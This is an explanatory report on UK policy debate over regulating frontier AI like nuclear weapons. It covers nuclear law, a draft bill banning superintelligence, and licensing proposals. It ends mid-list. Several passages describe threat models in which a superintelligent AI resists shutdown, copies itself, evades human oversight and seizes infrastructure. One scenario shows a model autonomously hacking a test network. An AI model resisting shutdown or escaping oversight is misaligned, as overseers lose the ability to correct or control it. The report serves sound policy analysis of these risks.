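# Should the UK regulate advanced AI as a risk comparable to nuclear weapons? The arguments and objections

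## How Britain governs AI and nuclear technology today

British ministers, MPs, peers and campaigners disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses a risk comparable to nuclear weapons, and about what Parliament should do if it does. They mostly argue about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. One fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Britain has had statutes on nuclear technology since the 1940s, but as of early December 2026 it had none on frontier AI.

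Official warnings about AI go much further than the law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He read from a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A statement from the Prime Minister's Office the same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), quoted Burnham on a "dangerous tipping point", by which he meant recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

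The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has warned of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted those words to the government in a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is a select committee, a group of MPs, peers or both that examines policy and makes recommendations the government need not accept. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the committee concluded that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

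### AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government established Britain's approach to AI regulation in March 2023 with a white paper, a statement of government policy. The European Union was then preparing a general AI law. Sunak's ministers decided against a British equivalent with a single AI regulator because they believed it would hold back innovation and slow the state's response to new technology, as the law firm CMS recounts in *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*. Instead, they left existing regulators to apply five non-statutory principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions.

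This approach works fairly well for AI with a settled use. The data protection regulator can deal with a system that handles personal records, and the medicines regulator with one that reads scans. But no particular regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that has finished training and has not yet reached a customer. The Labour government, in office since July 2024, has nonetheless kept this approach. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, it said the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, though it promised further action if the evidence called for it.

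On 30 May 2023, two months after the white paper, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but did not propose a law, a treaty or a regulator. Much of the later comparison with nuclear weapons also concerns how much priority AI risk should get. Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks* records that one speaker in the Lords debate of January 2026 went further and argued that AI should be *the* global priority.

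In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the same time his government turned a taskforce it had set up earlier that year into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He directed its work towards dangers such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and away from bias and freedom of speech.

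AISI, a research organisation inside the government's science department, is influential but has almost no legal power. By January 2026 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to the ministerial reply in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), and the government was providing up to £15 million through it for research on keeping advanced systems controllable. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told a parliamentary committee that AISI "complements the regulatory regimes we have" and described its regular contact with Ofcom, the communications regulator. Burnham's government also added £500 million in the Budget for a package that includes frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

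AISI is not a statutory regulator, so it has no powers under an Act of Parliament to inspect developers, give them orders or punish them. Developers let its staff test their models voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure when something goes wrong. It also does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In that case the company's view prevails, because no British body has a specific power to halt the release of a frontier model.

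Labour had promised to change this in its 2024 manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the speech named no AI bill and that the briefing notes gave no hint of what one would contain. The best clue came from Kyle, who in February 2024, while in opposition, had described a statutory code for AI companies. It would require them to tell the government when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, to run safety tests under independent oversight, and to share the test data.

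No government bill followed. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained 37 bills, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called AI legislation "conspicuously absent" in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The bill in the speech that bears most directly on AI would loosen rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let businesses test innovative AI products while regulators temporarily relax existing requirements. When peers debated AI regulation on 4 June 2026, the minister cited that bill as an example of how the government would make regulation "fit for the future" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

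In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee was mainly concerned with existing harms, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. Ministers responded on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham told the Liaison Committee ten days later that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and the government has set no timetable for an AI bill. Burnham said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then still before Parliament, could add some requirements, but conceded that it does not cover the wider problem.

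Britain has no statute on frontier AI, but data protection, equality, consumer and competition law all bind companies that use AI there. The gap is in the law on building and releasing the most capable models, the activity people have in mind when they compare AI to nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear weapons: treaties and crimes

The slogan "Regulate AI like nuclear" is ambiguous because British law treats nuclear weapons and nuclear power very differently. Weapons fall under treaties and criminal prohibitions, while nuclear power is a lawful, licensed business.

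The main treaty on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including Britain. Those five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone else, all other members promise not to acquire them, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty does not forbid Britain's own arsenal, so a universal ban on advanced AI would be stricter than the law that applies to Britain's nuclear weapons.

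The *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* has the most obvious title of Britain's statutes on nuclear explosions, but it is not the one in force. Section 1 would make it a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, to knowingly cause a nuclear explosion outside an armed conflict. Parliament passed the Act to give effect to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, and left a minister to appoint the day it would start, which was planned to wait for the treaty. The treaty has never taken effect because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. No minister has therefore appointed the day, and the official legislation website still marks the offence as "prospective".

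The working prohibition sits in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, in a part with the heading *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Under section 47 a person commits an offence, again with a maximum of life imprisonment, by doing any of the following:

- knowingly causing a nuclear weapon explosion;
- developing or producing a nuclear weapon, or taking part in either;
- possessing one;
- taking part in the transfer of one;
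- making military preparations with the intention of using one or threatening to.

The offence covers early and indirect help. A person "participates" in development by doing anything that helps someone else acquire the capability to produce or use a weapon, if the person knows or has reason to believe that the act will have that effect. An engineer who supplies a crucial part can therefore be guilty without ever handling the weapon. The law also covers nuclear explosive devices intended for peaceful purposes.

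Section 48 exempts acts in an armed conflict and acts authorised by the Secretary of State from the section 47 offence, which keeps the state's own weapons programme lawful. Section 47 also applies abroad only to a "United Kingdom person", so a foreign scientist who builds a weapon in a foreign country commits no crime under it. This gap matters less for weapons because treaties and other states' laws prohibit much of the same conduct, but AI has no equivalent network of treaties.

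### Nuclear power: permission with conditions

The state, by contrast, wants civil nuclear reactors to exist and to be safe, so it runs a licensing regime, which makes an activity illegal without prior permission from a regulator. Under section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may use a site to install or operate a reactor without a nuclear site licence. The same rule covers other installations on a prescribed list, including plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel. Section 2 requires a further permit for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium or uranium from irradiated material, processes that can also produce material for a bomb.

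The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants nuclear site licences. Parliament established it through the *Energy Act 2013*, and it took over the regulation of licensed sites in Great Britain in 2014. Section 67 of the Act gives it five purposes: nuclear safety, health and safety on nuclear sites, security, safeguards and transport. The ONR is a statutory corporation with its own legal identity and enforcement duties, and it recovers its licensing costs from licence applicants and holders.

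*Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for applicants, places the burden of proof on the company. Before ONR grants a licence, the company has to show that it is competent to run a nuclear site, that its safety arrangements are adequate, and that the location is suitable. It needs both the licence and a safety report justifying the start of construction before builders pour the first structural concrete that matters to nuclear safety. The licence covers one named company at one defined site, and the company cannot transfer it.

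ONR exercises most of its control after it grants a licence. A licence typically carries 36 standard conditions, most of which set a goal and let the company decide how to meet it. The conditions also let ONR impose hold points, which the company may not pass without ONR's consent. ONR can vary a condition at any time. British safety law also places a general duty on the company to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means that it must keep adding protection until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit.

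If an accident happens anyway, the 1965 Act makes the operator strictly liable, so people who suffer injury or property damage do not have to prove carelessness. They can claim for up to 30 years after the event. The operator must hold insurance or other approved funds to pay these claims, within limits that the government prescribes.

Nuclear safeguards, the international element of civil regulation, are accounting and inspection measures that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. ONR enforces the domestic rules, mainly under the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 and regulations that Parliament approved in 2019 for Britain's departure from the European Union's system. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an inspectorate that works with the United Nations, can verify civil material in Britain under a separate agreement. Britain entered that agreement voluntarily, as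 a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and it does not cover material in the weapons programme.

The two regimes overlap at Aldermaston and Burghfield, where the Atomic Weapons Establishment designs and builds Britain's warheads. Both are on ONR's map of licensed sites and, much like a power station, need a site licence under the 1965 Act, which governs whether the buildings are safe. Who may make a weapon at all is a separate question, covered by section 47.

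Ministers think the civil nuclear regime has become too heavy and are trying to slim it down, so campaigners who hold up nuclear licensing as a model for AI are not pointing to a fixed standard. An independent review under the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 that the system was "unnecessarily bureaucratic" and made 47 recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that one was to merge ONR with the regulator for defence nuclear safety. The government's May 2026 programme included a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out the reforms, but no AI bill. A minister said in June that the nuclear bill would arrive "when Parliamentary time allows" (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026).

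### What "comparable to nuclear weapons" can mean

People who call AI comparable to nuclear weapons may be making a claim about severity, about British law, or about international control.

As a claim about severity, "a risk comparable to nuclear weapons" means that the worst outcomes from AI would be as bad as nuclear war and that governments should give them the same priority. Signatories of the May 2023 statement committed themselves only to this. They also listed pandemics, which governments prepare for with vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance rather than nuclear-style site licences, so agreement about how severe a risk is settles very little about which legal instrument suits it.

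Anyone who applies the phrase to British law has to choose between the two regimes. A rule modelled on section 47 would make it a serious crime to build a certain kind of AI, or to knowingly help someone else build it. Under a rule modelled on the 1965 Act, companies could build it once they had satisfied a regulator, and would then face conditions, hold points and strict liability. The 1965 Act governs nuclear power stations, so a speaker who wants that model is not asking Parliament to treat AI like a weapon.

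Treating AI as comparable to nuclear weapons in international control would require a system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states accept limits on what they and their companies may build, and outside inspectors check that they comply. Britain cannot create such a system alone, however strict its own laws are.

Each claim is independent of the other two. Someone might think AI is as dangerous as nuclear war but see little use in a British licence, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and nobody can undo its release. Someone else might regard talk of extinction as fantasy but still want licensing to prevent cyber-attacks or fraud. Britain already licenses medicines and airlines, though neither threatens civilisation. A third person might support a treaty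 but oppose a national law that came before it, for fear of driving research abroad. Burnham's position in November 2026 followed a similar order, though not for the same reasons. He spoke of severe danger and sought agreement between states, but did not commit to a domestic licence.

The British debate has settled into four broad positions. Supporters of a ban want Parliament to outlaw the development of superintelligence, which is the aim of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Some parliamentarians, such as a speaker in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, want a moratorium and an international agreement. Supporters of licensing would let frontier development continue under a statutory regulator with the power to refuse or stop a model, and recent select committee reports have moved some way towards this position. The government would rather test models through AISI and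 seek agreement abroad first, through what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact among the G20 countries. Sceptics think the catastrophic risk is exaggerated, or at least a distraction, and want regulators to concentrate on the harms AI is already causing.

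## The case for banning superintelligence by law

Des Browne, Labour's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, believed while in government that nuclear war was the most dangerous threat facing humanity. In 2026, as he retired from the House of Lords, he argued in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an essay for the London defence think tank RUSI, that superintelligence is a threat of similar scale. He wrote that Britain should prohibit its development at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. The essay gives Browne's personal view.

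Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who has introduced a bill to this effect, and ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it, make much the same argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligent AI could overpower the state, including its armed forces and police.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control.
3. If people lost control of one, they could not get it back.
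4. The state must therefore stop developers before they succeed.

The claim about power rests on a difference between AI and a bomb. Browne writes that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent". It does nothing until someone uses it, whereas he expects a superintelligence to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. Sobel told the Commons that one built in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger said a superintelligence with hacking skills beyond any human's could seize power grids, financial systems and communications, and might use the threat of a lethal pathogen as leverage (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

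Browne supports the claim about control by comparing AI with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that the danger was extremely remote and went ahead. He argues that AI scientists have no such calculation, and no technical method in sight for controlling a system more intelligent than they are. Browne uses the comparison to argue that the burden of proof lies with the people who build the technology, who should show that the danger is negligible before they proceed, as the physicists did. The comparison does not show that disaster is likely, because a risk can be small even if nobody has calculated it.

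Sobel's strongest support on control comes from Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientific officer of AISI, the government's AI testing body. Irving thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Sobel quotes him in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* as saying that "the world should try hard to realise that plan".

The third premise is that a loss of control could be irreversible, which would prevent people from learning from the accident, as engineers have done to make most dangerous technologies safer. A December 2025 AISI report, which the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted in the January debate, described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Supporters' argument does not depend on this outcome being probable. Strasburger said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear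 industry.

Of the three premises, the case for a ban depends most on the one about control. If people could control a machine capable of defeating an army, it would be a weapon, and states have usually responded to a new weapon by acquiring it and trying to deny it to others. Irreversibility would also matter less, because operators who could reliably correct a system would seldom lose control of it permanently. And if developers could demonstrate control, a regulator could require them to do so to get a licence. Strasburger's argument that a small group in full command of a superintelligence could use it to make everyone else politically powerless would still apply. But that problem concerns who owns the system, and rules on ownership might deal with it.

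Much of the disagreement in the Lords is also about control. Lord Markham, a Conservative, opposed a one-sided moratorium because he feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get to superintelligence first. He said North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they need enriched uranium and huge plants that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide and that the first to build it would probably take all. But being first is an advantage only if the builder can control superintelligence. If Browne is right, the first country to build it would lose control along with everyone else. Markham's worry about secret development is harder to answer, since a British ban would not stop a North Korean laboratory.

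### How much support a ban has

In December 2025 ControlAI announced that more than 100 British lawmakers had backed its campaign. California Insider reported that they came from both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and included Browne and Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. By July 2026 the total was above 125, according to Fortune (2026), and Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign.

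These totals probably overstate support for a ban. Sobel describes the 125 as parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a security threat and want "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". A supporter of licensing could agree with that. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones told peers in January that ControlAI's proposals at the time included licences for advanced AI as well as a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence.

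A better measure is the letter of 11 September 2026 that asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill itself. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed it. That is roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

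The January debate was about a slightly different idea, an international moratorium, which would be a joint and perhaps temporary pause. Hunt asked what plans the government had for one. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, asked ministers to recognise the risk of extinction as a national security priority and to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until developers could build wisdom and love into machines, along with the means to shut them down safely. Hunt and Foster both thanked ControlAI for its help.

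Hunt's most interesting precedent was Britain's 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive for research. Mary Warnock's committee proposed it in the 1980s, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. Parliament could therefore set the limit before anyone could break it, and Hunt argued that the early rule later gave British embryology a competitive advantage. Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and said that every country had signed within two years. In fact, it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it, although the main producers moved quickly.

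Several peers accepted the danger but had doubts about a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called one "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term, because President Trump's administration would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, feared losing benefits in medicine and energy. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not commit the government to a moratorium or any other new law.

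Sobel's bill is closer to what a hereditary peer requested three weeks earlier, in a debate on 8 January that Parallel Parliament also records. He wanted the government to acknowledge the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and seek an international prohibition. The idea has since spread beyond the larger parties. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to call for similar restrictions and an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

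### The bill's progress and its text

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. It is a private member's bill, which an MP or peer introduces without government backing. Such bills seldom become law, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). The government said that day that it did not consider the bill the "right approach" but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. The bill was still not law in early December.

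ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that ControlAI wrote the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI published it the day before Sobel's speech. An MP can introduce a bill of this kind with little more than a title and supply the wording later, so the published draft is the main guide to what Sobel wants. The parts of the introduced bill that others have quoted match the draft almost exactly. Stan gives the bill's purpose in the draft's words, though she leaves "Security" out of the title. Pinsent Masons quotes the central definition with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities", which makes no legal difference.

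Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, model size or the compute (computing capacity) used in training.

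It does not mention autonomy either, so a hacking tool under close human direction could in principle qualify. Sobel's earlier amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was worded differently. It would have let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it covered systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

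A law that applied only to a finished superintelligence would come too late, on the supporters' own argument. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources are measurable inputs to AI development, and the Home Secretary would have to list compute as one. Large suppliers would record who was using their compute, how much and for what purpose, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
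- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names cyber-attack, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. In each case the system must be able to act without meaningful human direction.
- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, which is close to what Burnham and others call recursive self-improvement.

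Suppliers could still sell compute under supervision. Developers would have to take precautions against improving the listed skills. Section 14 would ban work on accelerants, with the same penalties as for developing superintelligence.

Under section 7, people commit the main offence if they intentionally try to develop an ASI system or help someone else do so, or if they recklessly disregard the risk that their work will lead to one. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defence to the intentional offence. Under section 8, a court considering recklessness must also disregard extra precautions that were meant to manage a superintelligence safely rather than prevent one.

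The draft is stricter here than some of its supporters' statements. Browne, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 others signed a call in 2025 for a prohibition that would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe to develop and the public consented. The draft sets no conditions for lifting the ban, so even if researchers solved the control problem, developers would still be committing a crime until Parliament changed the law.

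Ministers would get three main powers to enforce all this:

- In a challenge inspection, an inspector could enter business premises, demand records and test an AI system, and could forbid the company to watch the tests. A minister could order one at any organisation with duties under the bill, or anywhere on reasonable suspicion of a serious offence. The name echoes the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member state demand an inspection in another.
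- A suspension notice would order someone to stop an activity if the minister reasonably believed that they had broken the law or were likely to, and that carrying on could contribute to superintelligence.
- An emergency direction would do the same to a developer who had broken no rule, if one of the listed skills was approaching a level that endangered national security.

An emergency direction would lapse after six months unless the minister reviewed it and gave Parliament reasons for renewing it. Suspension notices have no time limit, though they seem to need one more, because a minister could issue one based on a belief about what a company was likely to do. The draft provides no appeal to a tribunal against either measure, so a company would have to rely on judicial review, in which a court decides whether the minister acted lawfully. Anyone who defied a direction or notice could go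 to prison for two years.

Section 32 would oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, with inspection, enforcement and measures to induce other countries to join. The government would have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting on the ban every six months and report to Parliament each year. It would fulfil its duty to seek a ban by trying, whether or not other states agreed. The domestic offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, with or without a treaty. Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce a treaty by itself, but says it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

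### A London laboratory under the bill

Suppose a laboratory in London trains a new general-purpose model, mainly to write better software. Before release, its testers put the model in a copy of a company's network and tell it to reach the payroll server. The previous model could not get past the first locked account, but the new one reaches the server without help.

Under Section 5, the model has one of the listed skills, cyber-attack capability, which means being able to gain unauthorised access to networks "independently". A system acts independently if people have no meaningful control over the important steps, and here the testers chose the target and the model did the rest. The definition does not require anyone to have attacked a real company.

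Under section 13, the improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase in the model's ability. Going from the first locked account to the payroll server surely counts. The same section would require developers to follow precautions that the Home Secretary had set out in regulations. They would have to filter training data, avoid rewarding a model for behaviour that contributes to hacking, and manage other skills that carry over to hacking, such as programming.

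If the laboratory trained the model to break into networks, the draft treats that as helping to develop superintelligence, and the laboratory has committed the intentional offence under section 7. If the model gained the skill as a by-product of learning to program, prosecutors would have to prove recklessness under section 8.

Recklessness requires both a substantial risk that the work would contribute to an ASI system and a laboratory that failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. The draft presumes the substantial risk from the material improvement alone. It does not set out how a defendant could rebut this presumption, but a court would probably let a defendant try, because human rights law protects the presumption of innocence.

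The laboratory's liability would then depend largely on whether it had followed the precautions. If it had not, and that failure had a material connection with the risk, this would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The laboratory would also have committed a separate offence under section 13, which carries a fine. If it had followed them, prosecutors would have to show that it had been careless about the risk or unreasonable in continuing, and they might well fail. The minister could still stop the work with an emergency direction.

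Models that are better at programming are generally better at hacking, so many ordinary improvements in general-purpose models would trigger the presumption. The regulations under section 13 would determine how much frontier development remained lawful in Britain. A home secretary could set precautions that most laboratories could meet, or that none could. The minister would have to publish the evidence and reasoning behind them, keep the burden proportionate to the risk, and review the assessment at least every six months. But Parliament would have only a weak check on the regulations, even though they could help to send someone to prison for life. They would use the negative procedure, under which they become law without a vote unless one of the Houses objects.

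### Prison sentences and fines

The maximum sentence for individuals who commit the main offences would be life imprisonment, as it is for making a nuclear weapon under section 47 of the 2001 Act. Junior staff could be liable too, because section 22 of the draft treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an offence as having committed it. To avoid liability, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would have to take seniority into account when sentencing. Under the draft, further rules would protect whistleblowers and encourage people to report accidents.

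A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. The Online Safety Act 2023 has much the same ceiling. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion:

- The maximum basic fine is 10% of £20 billion, or £2 billion.
- Its average daily turnover is £20 billion divided by 365, or about £54.8 million.
- If the offence continues, the court can add up to 5% of that figure, or about £2.7 million, for each day.

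Thirty more days would therefore add up to £82 million to the fine, and a full year up to £1 billion. The £18 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below £180 million, including start-ups with no sales. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data, code and hardware, and normally have them destroyed. For a laboratory whose main asset is one model, confiscation could hurt more than the fine.

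### Objections to the drafting

The ban on automated AI research looks the most likely to cover work that laboratories already do. The research it covers includes designing, training and testing AI systems, generating data for them, and managing research from start to finish. An AI system has too much autonomy if it materially influences the methods or designs and no person has approved these before "each material stage". A researcher might leave an AI agent running overnight to try out training methods, pick the best and start the next round. If each round is a material stage, the researcher may be committing a crime that carries a life sentence. Automated searches for better neural network designs, which researchers have run for decades, might also fall under the ban.

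Supporters can reply that the ban leaves room for AI assistants, provided that people approve the plan at each stage. This would slow research down, which supporters want because a process that runs faster than people can review it is the most likely to produce a superintelligence without warning. The reply defends the aim well, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher must approve each new round of work that an AI does overnight. The draft also defines an accelerant as an objective but then bans "activities" that fall within its description, so it is unclear whether using an existing agent is a crime or only trying to build a more autonomous one. Parliament could fix both problems by defining a stage and exempting routine tools.

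Defensive cyber-security raises a more awkward problem. Security firms break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A firm that trained an AI agent to do this on its own would be deliberately improving a listed skill, and the draft has no exemption for authorised testing. Even protecting hospitals would not be a defence. The same would apply to the state, because the draft binds the Crown, but the law on nuclear weapons exempts work that a minister has authorised.

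Supporters' best answer is that an autonomous hacking system is dangerous whoever trains it, since it may escape or be stolen. A British firm could also keep its engineers in charge of each important step, so that the agent would not count as independent. That would reduce the risk, but it might leave defenders slower than attackers who use fully autonomous systems from abroad, which the law could not prevent because it would cover only work done substantially in the UK. The draft could also make it harder to follow the advice of some opponents of a ban. Timandra Harkness, writing in UnHerd (2026), called attempts to prevent increasingly autonomous AI "futile" and urged governments to make critical infrastructure more resilient instead. Testing that infrastructure properly may require the tools that the draft would forbid. An obvious amendment would be to exempt supervised defensive work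 under licence, though this would bring the bill closer to a licensing regime.

The definition of superintelligence may also be too vague for criminal law, because people should be able to know in advance what counts as a crime. Investigators can identify a nuclear explosive by its materials and design. To establish that an AI system could defeat the police or the army, they would have to predict the outcome of a contest that had never happened, and experts would disagree. The draft also does not define "serious damage" to national security.

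Supporters can reply that a more precise test would soon be out of date. A limit based on compute, for instance, would miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay under it. British law also already punishes breaches of broad duties, including the duty on nuclear operators to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". But individuals who break that duty face at most two years in prison, and regulators have spent decades explaining what it requires.

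Prosecutors would seldom need to prove that anyone had built a superintelligence, since they could charge a laboratory over its work on precursor skills. The most important vague term in practice is therefore "material improvement", which depends on what an expert would call meaningful. Regulations could set test scores as evidence of an improvement, but under section 13 that evidence would not be conclusive, so a company could stay below every published threshold and still face prosecution. The draft also contains simpler mistakes, such as a penalty for an offence under section 13(7) when the offence is in section 13(9). A parliamentary committee could correct those quickly, but fixing "material improvement" would require deciding how much a British model may lawfully improve.

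## The case for licences and a regulator with power to stop a model

In June 2023 Lucy Powell, then Labour's digital spokesperson, proposed that companies should need a licence to build the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. Fox News reported that she pointed to medicines and nuclear power as "good examples of how this can be done". She wanted the government to regulate how companies develop the technology rather than ban particular technologies outright.

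Her two examples require approval at different stages. A nuclear operator needs its licence before it builds a reactor. A drug company can invent a medicine without permission, but it needs approval to test the drug on people and further approval, based on the trial results, to sell it. A nuclear-style licence for AI would therefore come before training, and a medicines-style licence before release. Powell spoke of a licence to build, which is closer to the nuclear version.

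Labour weakened the idea before it won power. The statutory code that Peter Kyle described in February 2024 would have required companies to notify the government but not to get its permission, and even that never became a bill. In September 2026 the AI minister told Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), which presumably includes licensing.

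Ministers now agree with supporters of licensing that AI companies should not be left to manage the risks alone. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, told the Commons that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage them. He promised stronger cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Supporters think he should have gone one step further, because a company that is a poor judge of its own model's risks should not have the final say on releasing it.

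Supporters of licensing also argue from history. In the Lords debate of June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, a speaker said that AI, like nuclear technology, has both civilian and military uses, but that private companies are developing it, whereas government laboratories did the early nuclear work. The British state could control its first reactors because it owned them, but it owns no frontier AI model, so it has to rely on the law or on the companies' goodwill.

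### What the select committee found missing

*Guardrails for growth*, by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the most detailed parliamentary case for new powers. The committee's members are Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs. They began hearing evidence on 13 October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about this evidence (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI and government officials appeared last.

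The committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements and made recommendations on each. The first is that Britain has no definition of acceptable harm and no thresholds for risk. The committee believes the government should set both, with advice from researchers, and answer to Parliament for them. At present each company sets its own limits and can change them.

Three of the gaps concern what happens inside a company before the public sees a model:

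- No British body has a statutory right of access to a model.
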